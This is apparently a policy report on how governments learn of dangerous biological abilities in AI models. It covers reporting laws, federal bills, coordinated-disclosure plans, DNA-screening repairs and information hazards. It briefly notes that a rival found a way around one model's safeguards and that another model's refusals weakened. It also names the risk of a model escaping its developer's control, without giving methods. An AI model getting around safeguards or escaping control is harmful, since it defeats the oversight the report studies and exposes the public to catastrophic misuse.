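Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This duty does cover unreleased models, but it works better for a model that might escape its developer's control than for one with dangerous knowledge of biology. A developer could truthfully report that internal use was safe without mentioning how much the model would help a novice outside the company.

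An employee could tell officials what the summary left out. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain staff for warning the state's attorney general or federal authorities that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a worrying biology result might have to rely on general whistleblower law.

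New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 introduces yearly independent audits from 2028 to check that companies comply, as Tam explains. Connecticut has adopted narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. A shorter deadline helps after a theft or an attack, but it does not help when a company finds that a model has a biological ability during an ordinary test.

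California may go further. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the governor has recommended letting the state shut down a model in an emergency and having independent evaluators continuously oversee every major AI company. Evaluators who worked with a company all year could learn of a biology result soon after its own staff did. These are still recommendations, and the legislature does not return until 7 December.

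### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act has the earliest notification requirement. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the developer learns that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before training begins, but not whether the model will be good at biology.

Governments get more information through the code of practice. Signing it is optional, and Meta refused, but it gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. The code always requires an assessment of biological risks, so it covers biology more explicitly than the American schemes do. Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework, which must include an estimate of when the company will build a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far. This comes close to requiring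 companies to give notice when they forecast that they will cross a threshold.

A company must send the AI Office its report on a model's risks, including test results, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 working days later. The AI Office could therefore receive the full biology results three weeks after the public gets the model.

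Signatories also have to report serious incidents, and the deadline depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious security breach, including the theft of a model
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The code requires its signatories to report the theft of a model even if nobody has been hurt, which makes it more useful than SB 53 for a government worried about biological weapons. But the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the market, so it may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the Act, and the code's signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who warn the authorities about systemic risks.

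China requires more before a release, but its checks deal largely with forbidden content. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with regulators. The rules exempt organisations that don't offer the technology to the public in China, so the checks wouldn't reveal a dangerous ability in a model that a company used only internally. A national framework of September 2025 warns that AI could spread knowledge of biological weapons, but it isn't binding.

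### What Washington did with what it knew

The US government has intervened over particular models at least twice, both times in June 2026. The first time, a rival company reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and the government then issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline.

Mandiner's Hungarian-language *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said the models' hacking abilities had led the Commerce Department to resort "awkwardly" to an export law. Export controls are meant to keep technology out of foreign hands, so they are poorly suited to concerns about what any user, American or not, could do with a product.

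Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to preview GPT-5.6 for the government, although the June order didn't require it to. Hashim and colleagues write that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

In the Fable case, the decisive information came from a competitor when customers were already using the model. The competitor could find the flaw in Anthropic's safeguards only because it had access to the product. Outsiders are less likely to find such a flaw in an unreleased model, so officials would depend more on the developer for that information.

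A developer could also dispute a biological warning more easily than a working hack. The events of June 2026 therefore don't show that officials would act on a biological warning, or that they would know what to do with one.

### Bills before Congress

Several bills would replace these improvised arrangements, but none had become law by early December 2026. The table lists the main ones by how much they would involve the government.

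| Proposal | Status | Notice | Access | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced 25 June | Dangerous capabilities, breaches and incidents, within seven days of discovery | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July; one sponsor is revising it | Incidents; auditors report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours | Independent auditors | Not routinely, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model |
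| American AI Security Act | Introduced 10 November | Training, safety tests and release plans, before release | National Security Agency, 30 days plus a possible 30 | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December | Incidents | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or outside use | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |
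| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | As part of seeking approval | Independent verification organisations | Required before release |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, leaked in October | Major incidents; evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | Registered outside evaluators | None, but a federal judge could halt a model |

The AI Incident Reporting Act, the simplest of the bills, comes closest to requiring notice at discovery. Developers would have seven days from discovering a dangerous capability to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the department would decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. The bill's effect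 would depend largely on those decisions, including whether developers would have to report a capability they couldn't rule out or only one they had proved.

The American AI Security Act is the most explicit about biology. MeriTalk reports that its government reviews would cover serious cyber threats and assistance with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A new model would be reviewed before its release and again after any substantial modification, but apparently not when staff start using it internally. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead.

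A 30-day review would have delayed the release of GPT-6.2 Astra by eight days, to 25 November, if the National Security Agency had received the model on 26 October, when SecureBio did. With the extension, the review would have ended on 25 December.

Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat who introduced the bill with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His point about clearances is strong in biology, since an official with access to intelligence may know which weapons particular groups are trying to make. The claim about capacity is more doubtful, because CAISI has no permanent leader and SecureBio worked quickly on GPT-6.2 Astra.

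FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave most of the checking to independent organisations. FRONTIER grew out of a 269-page draft from June, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. That draft would have had developers report incidents to both federal and state regulators, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that FRONTIER's emergency power would cover models in development or internal use as well as released ones, but only if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

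Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is now rewriting the bill. The new version would expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't signed on to the changes. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but there was still no bill text a week later, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

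SAFE AI would give the government the earliest and fullest view, because its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff used them. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the legislation on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes incident reporting and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A draft text followed on 2 December, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service.

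Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the recent bills but criticise its timetable. The emergency power would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, evaluators might not arrive until the middle of 2028. Senator Adam Schiff introduced another bill, MONITOR, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It goes furthest on approval because every covered model would need permission before release.

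### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic's draft would allow the government to stop a model in far fewer circumstances. It would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation, a company spokesperson told AFP (*Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm as large as that in SB 53's definition. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

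The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. He has a point about speed, since officials could no longer issue an order like the one against Fable 5 without going to court. But the more important weakness for early notice is that evaluators would have to report a risk only if it was imminent, as under FRONTIER.

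Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for much more six weeks later. His outline of 30 November included compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, a government power to block unsafe models, and independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A law would have to specify whether the government sees those assessments before training or only later, because the timing greatly affects how early it learns of the risks.

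### Incidents, bans and votes

Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give developers 15 days to tell the Department of Homeland Security about a covered incident, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in might not have counted, because it began inside a test with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Developers find models' biological abilities almost entirely through structured tests, so the testing exclusion would exempt nearly all of those findings from reporting.

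At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and federal approval before any advanced system goes into use. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that their bill would set prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. A department that approved each system would presumably learn about its biological abilities, though the bill would do much more than that.

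Leading senators have also discussed a compromise. In September, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he was working with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the senators' bill would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block some releases. The senators hadn't published a text by then, and in October Hashim and Irwin thought a deal was far off.

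All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again. Sanders has already said he will, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The new Congress will be friendlier, since Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as Lau and colleagues report. But Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry, could veto a bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans.

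### What officials would still not learn about biology

In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations claimed that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do. That is roughly right. Both know more about released models, though they tend to get the details on release day.

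Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer finds it can no longer rule out that a new model would help novices make a known biological weapon. It plans to release the model on 30 May. Neither California nor New York would require an incident report, because nothing has gone wrong. California might receive a summary about internal use, but this could leave out misuse by the public. The European Commission would probably know the model existed and might have the developer's forecast, but the test results wouldn't be due until release. CAISI could learn of the result in March if the developer chose to tell it.

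The law therefore does not guarantee officials any account of the ability until 30 May, when everyone else can read one too. If the company never released the model, the law might never guarantee them one.

Developers' published reports could also be incomplete. California lets developers redact them to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, and doesn't automatically give officials a fuller copy. It also doesn't require developers to publish test scores for a version of the model without safeguards.

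Governments also have no reliable way to hear about attempted misuse. Anthropic says it shared intelligence about its five biological cases with the authorities where appropriate, but the company decided what was appropriate. Another developer could ban users like these without telling anyone, and the users could move to a rival's model the next day.

Governments are told least about specialised models. SB 53 covers only very large general-purpose models. The EU's guidelines usually treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, images or video, which leaves out tools that design proteins or genomes. Since the 2023 order ended, the makers of such tools have had no equivalent duty to tell the US government what they are training. The group of agencies that monitors AI and biology under the July 2026 research policy might notice a new tool without being told. But if a university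 released a tool that let an ordinary AI agent do something dangerous for the first time, none of these laws would require the university or the company whose agent had gained the ability to report it.

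## What could a government do with an early warning?

If a law had required the developer in that example to report in March, officials would have had 90 days before the release. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) set out in some detail what should happen after such a report. They interviewed 66 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society, and revised their plan as the interviews went on.

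### Finders, coordinators and defenders

The plan adapts the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until its maker has had time to fix it. Researchers sometimes report such flaws through a go-between, and O'Brien and colleagues want a go-between for reports of dangerous AI abilities too.

The finder is whoever discovers the ability, usually the developer, though it could be a hired tester, an independent researcher or a government laboratory. The finder tells a coordinator, an office that collects reports, picks out the serious ones and sends them to the defenders, the people who can do something about the danger. For a biological threat, the defenders might include health officials, the developer itself and the companies that make DNA.

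A coordinator gives a company with a worrying result someone to call. O'Brien and colleagues would put the coordinator's office inside the US government, and estimate that it would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. They considered several parts of the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, but found no obvious place for it. They also want a deadline for reports, and cite two precedents from cybersecurity: a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious incident, and the one-hour limit for federal agencies.

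The plan was meant to help close four gaps that they saw in 2024:

- an evaluation gap, because tests were unreliable and experts disagreed about which abilities were dangerous
- a reporting gap, because companies feared leaks and legal trouble, and employees who spoke up had no protection
- a coordination gap, because no US office had both the job of passing reports between agencies and the staff to do it
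- a defence gap, because for some risks nobody in government was clearly responsible

Since then, California has protected some whistleblowers, and CAISI has signed agreements to test more companies' models. The coordination gap has probably grown, because the 2023 order that sent test results to the Commerce Department is no longer in force. The defence gap was always smaller for biology than for newer risks such as AI systems that deceive people, since health agencies already had relevant expertise and legal duties.

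O'Brien and colleagues argue that early warning works only if attackers don't yet know about a dangerous ability or can't yet get a model that has it. Either condition gives defenders time. Neither holds once someone has published an open-weight model and other people have noticed what it can do.

### A warning about a virus-designing tool

They illustrate the plan with an imaginary biological case, which runs as follows:

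1. A developer builds a new version of a biological design tool. Academic researchers test it before release and find that it could speed up the development of biological weapons. Forecasts suggest that many others could build an equivalent within six to 12 months, and that one of them might publish it.
2. The researchers tell the developer, which has to report the finding to the coordinator. If the developer keeps quiet, they can go to the coordinator themselves as whistleblowers.
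3. The coordinator passes the report to a working group on AI and biology, led by the Defense Department or the Department of Health and Human Services.
4. A Defense Department laboratory checks the finding by experiment. The group brings in other agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to work out what kinds of pathogen the tool could help produce and to strengthen defences against them.
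5. Over the longer term, the group monitors similar tools and asks the developer to limit access to people with a recognised institution and a good reason. It works with DNA makers on better screening, and government scientists see whether the tool can help them design vaccines.

The government might also require every design to carry a signed digital record of the user's request, which a DNA maker could inspect before filling the order.

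The fourth step, confirming that a design works as a dangerous virus, is the hardest. A laboratory would have to make the virus, and an accident there could start the outbreak officials were trying to prevent. Other countries might also mistake the work for a weapons programme. Testing a harmless stand-in would be safer but would leave some doubt, as it does in companies' own tests. O'Brien and colleagues count this check as part of the immediate response, but laboratory work can be slow. Hong and colleagues' trial with novices, for example, ran for eight weeks. Officials would probably have to begin some of the later measures before they had proof.

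In a second imaginary case, which ends better, a company finds partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. US agencies use the model to find the weak points, then repair them. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve almost nothing. The biological case ends while agencies are still working on vaccines and screening, so we don't learn whether they finish before the tool spreads.

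### How long the defences take

The quickest measures control who can use a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. Developers can also change a model's behaviour quickly. OpenAI restored GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals within a week of hearing from SecureBio that they had weakened.

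Within days, officials could also ask the developer to guard the model more closely against theft, ask rival companies to test their own models for the same ability, warn allied governments, and ask intelligence agencies whether any group seems to be looking for this kind of help. Some of these conversations involve secrets, so they would go quickly only if the people on both sides already had security clearances.

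Other measures, such as building a difficult new test, take months. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work to repair the software that screens DNA orders.

The defences that take longest to prepare would help most once a disease was spreading. RAND (2026) proposed nine layers of defence against AI-enabled biological attacks, from limits on access to AI tools to rapid outbreak response, and warned that some would take years to build, test and introduce. Cleaner indoor air would help against almost any airborne disease, but it would surely take years too, because a great many buildings would need refitting. Even the Covid-19 vaccines depended on years of earlier work on vaccine platforms, the reusable methods that scientists adapt to each new virus.

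| Measure | Time needed | Basis for the estimate | Must officials know the pathogen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can use a closed model | Hours or days | The order about Claude Fable 5 | No |
| Restore a model's refusals | About a week | OpenAI's correction to GPT-6.2 Astra | No |
| Warn allies and intelligence agencies | Days, if staff have clearances | A rough judgement | No |
| Build a difficult new test | About five months | UK AISI's hacking test | No |
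| Improve DNA-screening software | About ten months | The repair that Microsoft led | No |
| Require every DNA maker to screen | Years | US guidance in 2023, but still no universal rule in June 2026 | No |
| Make a new vaccine | 326 days, with a target of 100 | Covid-19 and CEPI's plan | Yes |
| Build up disease surveillance, stockpiles and cleaner indoor air | Years | A rough judgement, in line with RAND's warning | Mostly no |

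A 90-day warning is long enough for the first three measures and could give a head start on the next two, but it would make little difference to the rest. A government that waited for a notice before building a disease-surveillance system would almost certainly be too late. RAND argues that the United States should start on the slow defences now, because waiting until the danger is undeniable would leave the country without them for a long time.

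Most of the slow defences also work against natural pandemics, so a government can justify them without any notice from an AI company. The case for early notice should therefore include only what the notice adds, which is mainly the quick measures and perhaps a reason to hurry the slower ones.

### Ten months to repair DNA screening

The ten-month repair of a weakness in the screening of DNA orders is the closest biology has come to a real trial of coordinated disclosure. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that AI design tools exposed the weakness while they were preparing for a workshop. In an October 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, they and two partners described whom they told and when.

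The researchers first took the problem to Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, two large DNA makers that could check it. They then shared a paper privately with a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity officials at the White House's science office. One of those officials called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a security term for a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix.

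Microsoft and its partners then set up a response team like those that handle computer emergencies. Around July 2024, when they had a fix ready, they told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries. They published a first version of the research in December 2024 and the full paper, in *Science*, in October 2025. Even then they held back the most sensitive material. Scientists who want it have to apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, and explain who they are and why they need it.

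The order of disclosure worked well, and it is roughly the order O'Brien and colleagues had in mind. But the government played a small part. The companies heard before the White House did, and the people who made the repair were mostly in industry and nonprofits. For this kind of weakness, telling the right companies early seems to have mattered more than telling officials early.

Officials could have done more about what came after. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) points out that screening standards still vary between companies and that no universal rule requires them all to screen orders equally well. An attacker could look for the company with the weakest screening. A voluntary group can offer its members better software, but only a government can require every company in the country to use it. Compulsory screening was also among the safeguards that the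 surveyed experts expected to lower the risk of an epidemic.

The United States has moved slowly on this. The government issued guidance in 2023 and wrote a framework in 2024 to steer federal research money towards companies that screen. By October 2025 it was rewriting the framework. A notice about a new AI ability might have given officials a reason to finish sooner, though they already knew about a demonstrated weakness and still hadn't finished.

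Ten months is also rather long compared with the time an AI company's notice would give. If an equivalent open-weight model appeared 210 days after the discovery, as in the earlier worked example, a ten-month repair begun on the day of discovery would finish about three months too late. Microsoft's team had no such deadline, but only because the design tools were already public. The team relied on attackers not knowing about the weakness, and apparently nobody disclosed it.

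The repair won't last forever, either. Horvitz was careful not to claim that the whole problem was solved. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the consortium's board, wants to repeat the exercise about every six months, because the AI tools in the original study were already two years old. The next repair should be quicker now that the people involved know each other, but it would have to be much quicker to keep up with that schedule.

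### Software patches and human bodies

In cybersecurity, the best example of defenders using an early warning is the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, which let Anthropic's partners repair their software first. SecureBio calls this an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to do it. The release was close to a hacking case that O'Brien and colleagues had written two years earlier.

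Doing the same in biology would be much harder. Most of the skill needed to repair a software flaw is the skill of finding it, so giving the model to defenders first helps them. The software's owner can test a fix by running the attack again on an isolated machine, then send it to millions of computers. Not everyone installs the fix, but those who do are protected from that flaw.

The human body can't be patched like software. If a model could help a novice make a known virus, giving hospitals early access to the model would do very little for patients. A vaccine developer might use it to find a promising design, but would still have to test the vaccine on volunteers, manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

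Defenders have one advantage in biology, as Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS explained in the Microsoft podcast. A biological threat can't hurt anyone until someone has physically made it, so defenders can concentrate on the fairly small number of companies that sell DNA and equipment. Stricter screening is the closest equivalent to a software patch, and in a sense the Microsoft repair was one. Screening makes an attack harder to prepare, but it doesn't help people once a disease is spreading.

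The physical work also makes the warning harder to interpret. SecureBio argues that, before Mythos appeared, experts had a fairly clear idea of which hacking skills would be dangerous. In biology, they expect a model's help to increase gradually, with no obvious point at which it becomes dangerous. A government might therefore hesitate longer over a biological warning, even though the defences take longer to put in place.

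OpenAI has tried giving biological defenders a head start. In May 2026 it began offering GPT-Rosalind, a restricted model for the life sciences, to selected US and allied agencies that work on public health and biodefence (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). The agencies can use it for early-warning systems, outbreak planning, diagnostics and countermeasures. OpenAI also pays for vetted outside developers to build defensive tools with the model. CEPI is using it to help speed up vaccine development, including for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda caused by a strain with no licensed vaccine.

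This could speed up the early stages of research, but it doesn't give governments early notice. A health agency that uses GPT-Rosalind learns how that model can help with its own work, but not how OpenAI's next general model might help an attacker. OpenAI also chooses who gets access. Buntz notes that the company launched the programme about a week after President Trump postponed an executive order on reviewing models before release. He signed the order in June.

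### A place to share secrets

Governments already have some of the information officials need to assess a biological warning. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a particular group has tried to recruit a virologist or buy certain equipment. The AI developer doesn't know this, and the agency doesn't know what the developer's users have been asking, so each has only part of the evidence about whether an AI's ability is likely to be misused.

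*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent office where companies and government agencies would exchange classified and commercially sensitive information. It would be modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Its staff would test frontier models against real intelligence about threats, take companies' reports of suspicious behaviour and send out warnings in a crisis. Hersman, a GovAI researcher who used to run the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, recommends that the center start with biology.

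Few people could take part under this proposal, because security clearances are slow to get and go only to US citizens, while AI companies employ many people from other countries. Hersman therefore wants a small core of cleared experts, one-off briefings for others when necessary, and less secret versions of reports that more people can read.

Export-control laws restrict information that could help spread weapons, so a company that describes a dangerous test result in detail risks breaking the law and may be safer saying nothing. Companies that share findings with each other might also seem to be colluding against competitors. A center with clear legal authority could reduce both problems, though Hersman thinks changing some of the export rules may require new legislation.

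To make companies willing to talk, she would forbid using shared information to punish them, keep identifiable user records out of the center, and give it no law-enforcement role. This makes sense after the Fable episode, which she says damaged trust on both sides. But if a company's report suggested that a real person was trying to make a weapon, somebody would have to investigate. The center would need a separate route to the police for such cases, with rules that companies understood beforehand.

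The advantage of a fusion center over a simple duty to report is that information goes both ways. A developer that learned which threats the government considers realistic could design better tests and filters. If the government received only notices, it would still have to guess whether anyone was likely to use the reported ability.

### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Hersman compares the handling of Fable and Mythos to a pickup game, where players make up the rules as they go along. The government forced the models offline on 12 June and Anthropic restored them on 30 June, so the two sides spent 18 days settling something they could have discussed months earlier. SecureBio fears that officials would improvise again if a model suddenly became dangerous in biology, when mistakes could do far more harm.

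SecureBio has a three-part plan to prevent this. The government would require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses, and would give some legal protection to developers that submit their models for testing and fix the problems. Testers would standardise their methods so that scores could be compared across companies' models. A national standard would limit advanced biological abilities to users whose identity and purpose had been checked.

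The first two parts would make warnings more reliable, and the third would limit the damage if a warning came late. SecureBio is paid to test models, so it would probably gain from more testing, but the case for comparable scores is still strong. SecureBio acknowledges that the plan leaves the hardest decisions to policymakers: who declares that a model has become dangerous, and what happens then.

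The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, which Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and Michael McQuade published in August 2026, deals with the slower defences. Its central idea is to deter biological attacks by making them likely to fail. An attacker has less to gain if they expect doctors to notice the outbreak early, investigators to trace it and factories to produce treatments quickly.

The report recommends compulsory biological testing of frontier models before release, incident reporting and compulsory DNA screening. Most of its other recommendations concern what should exist before any warning arrives:

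- a national monitoring system that looks for known and unknown pathogens, partly by testing wastewater
- a fund for that system, with emergency money that becomes available automatically
- a reserve of private laboratories, computers and factories that the government can call on, as it can call on airlines' aircraft in wartime
- hospitals with contracts for clinical trials agreed in advance
- prototype vaccines for the families of viruses that seem most dangerous

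These preparations would make an early warning far more useful because, with the slow work already done, even a few weeks' notice might be enough to help. Even if the warning named no pathogen, officials could put the trial hospitals on alert, increase wastewater testing or move a family of viruses up the list.

Resilience won't deter everyone. Someone who wants to kill at random may not care about being caught, and may be content with an attack that mostly fails. RAND suggests cutting off such people's access to materials and information, and using the threat of detection mainly against better-organised groups and states. It also warns that several of its defences would be ineffective if the United States acted alone, because an attacker could buy what they need abroad.

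### If nobody is ready

Critics could accept all this and still say that an early warning is useless today because the agencies that would receive it aren't ready to act. There is good evidence for this besides CAISI's lack of a permanent leader. In April 2026 CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported from a workshop that many experts think the United States is more vulnerable to biological threats than ever. The same month, the White House asked Congress to cut $356 million from the federal office responsible for health emergencies and to end a programme that prepares hospitals for disasters, though it spared vaccine work and the national stockpile.

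The objection holds for defences that only a government can provide. If a government has no plan to increase disease monitoring, it won't create one within 90 days of receiving a notice. Officials had the same problem with the bird-flu papers.

The case for telling governments early is weaker for the quick measures, because many of the defenders aren't government agencies. DNA makers repaired their software after Microsoft told them about a weakness, and an official could have helped just by forwarding them a notice. Companies can sometimes warn each other without involving the government, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that a private coordinator might work. But a private body couldn't compare the warning with secret intelligence or force a reluctant company to act.

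Early notices might also make governments better prepared over time, because politicians rarely spend money on a danger that nobody has shown them. In 2024 Ted Lieu, who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, told Politico that fear of frontier models wasn't enough to legislate on, and that he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm". A file of specific test results would support a budget request better than general worry about AI. The bird-flu dispute led to new rules, although officials spent years revising them.

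A coordinator's cost gives a rough idea of how effective early action must be. Suppose the office costs $8 million a year and receives one serious biological notice a year, about an ability that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion loss, the figures used earlier. The expected loss is $1.6 billion, so the office pays for itself if early action prevents 0.5% of it. If the chance is one in a million, early action would have to prevent half of the expected loss, which is hardly believable. The office would also handle hacking reports, which adds to its benefits, but the defenders' own work costs money too. The proposed cut to the health-emergency office alone is more than 40 times the coordinator's budget, so a government could easily pay for the warnings and neglect the response.

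Agencies could find out fairly cheaply whether they are ready to use an early warning. O'Brien and colleagues advise AI companies to write down in advance what they would do about each dangerous ability and whom they would call, and Hersman wants officials and companies to rehearse a crisis together. Officials could run such an exercise with a made-up notice about a model that could help make biological weapons, once with the notice arriving 90 days before the model's release and once with it arriving on the day. If officials responded in much the same way both times, their agencies would need better plans before they could make much use of earlier notice.

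## What could go wrong if governments are told early?

Some critics think early notice could do harm even if the agencies receiving it are well prepared. Officials might leak the information, want the model's dangerous capabilities for themselves, or use what they learn to control which models people can buy. Companies might respond by testing less. Many of these dangers come mainly from letting officials test a model or forbid its release, so they count less against a written notice alone.

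### Warnings that help attackers

Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. A notice to a government about biological risk could reveal hazardous details, such as which laboratory problems a model solved. Even a notice without details could do harm by drawing attention to an idea. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his colleagues became aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

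Governments don't always keep secrets well. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people, most of whom had gone through background checks. People who pass those checks can also be dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, although a later review found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove it.

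The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking a notice, the chance that at least one of n readers does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is about 5% for five readers, 18% for 20 and 33% for 40.

A secure channel can protect a notice from interception, record who opened it and limit the number of readers. O'Brien and colleagues also want the office that receives reports to collect only what it needs to pass them to the right agency. But no channel can stop a trusted reader from misusing the information, or stop outsiders from drawing conclusions from what officials do next. If an agency suddenly asked every DNA maker to look out for one family of viruses, an attacker who heard about the request could guess what the new model was good at. Officials could hide the reason by strengthening screening for many families at once, but that would take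 more work.

The best reply is that most companies publish a summary of a model's abilities when they release it, so a leaked notice would usually reveal the same facts only a few weeks early. Stealing the model would also help an attacker far more than stealing a page of test scores. O'Brien and colleagues warn that researchers who have no trusted office to tell may publish a dangerous finding instead.

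Officials also have to decide how long to keep the information from the public. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the US government may want to stay vague about the most advanced abilities for a while to give itself time to respond. But it also sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive information, because outside experts could then help, and too much secrecy could make other countries suspicious.

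The risk of a leak is a good reason to keep a notice short and free of sensitive details, but not to withhold it from officials. Leaks are a stronger objection to giving testers access to the model, because they may hold a version with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require anyone with that kind of access to protect the model as strictly as its sensitivity demands.

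### Governments that want the weapon

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but Soviet leaders secretly expanded their programme. They ran much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

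In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got a clear view of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The convention has no inspectors. It allows work for peaceful and protective purposes, and a factory can use much of the same equipment for vaccines as for weapons. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action. From 1995 negotiators worked on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that the system wouldn't catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets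 at risk.

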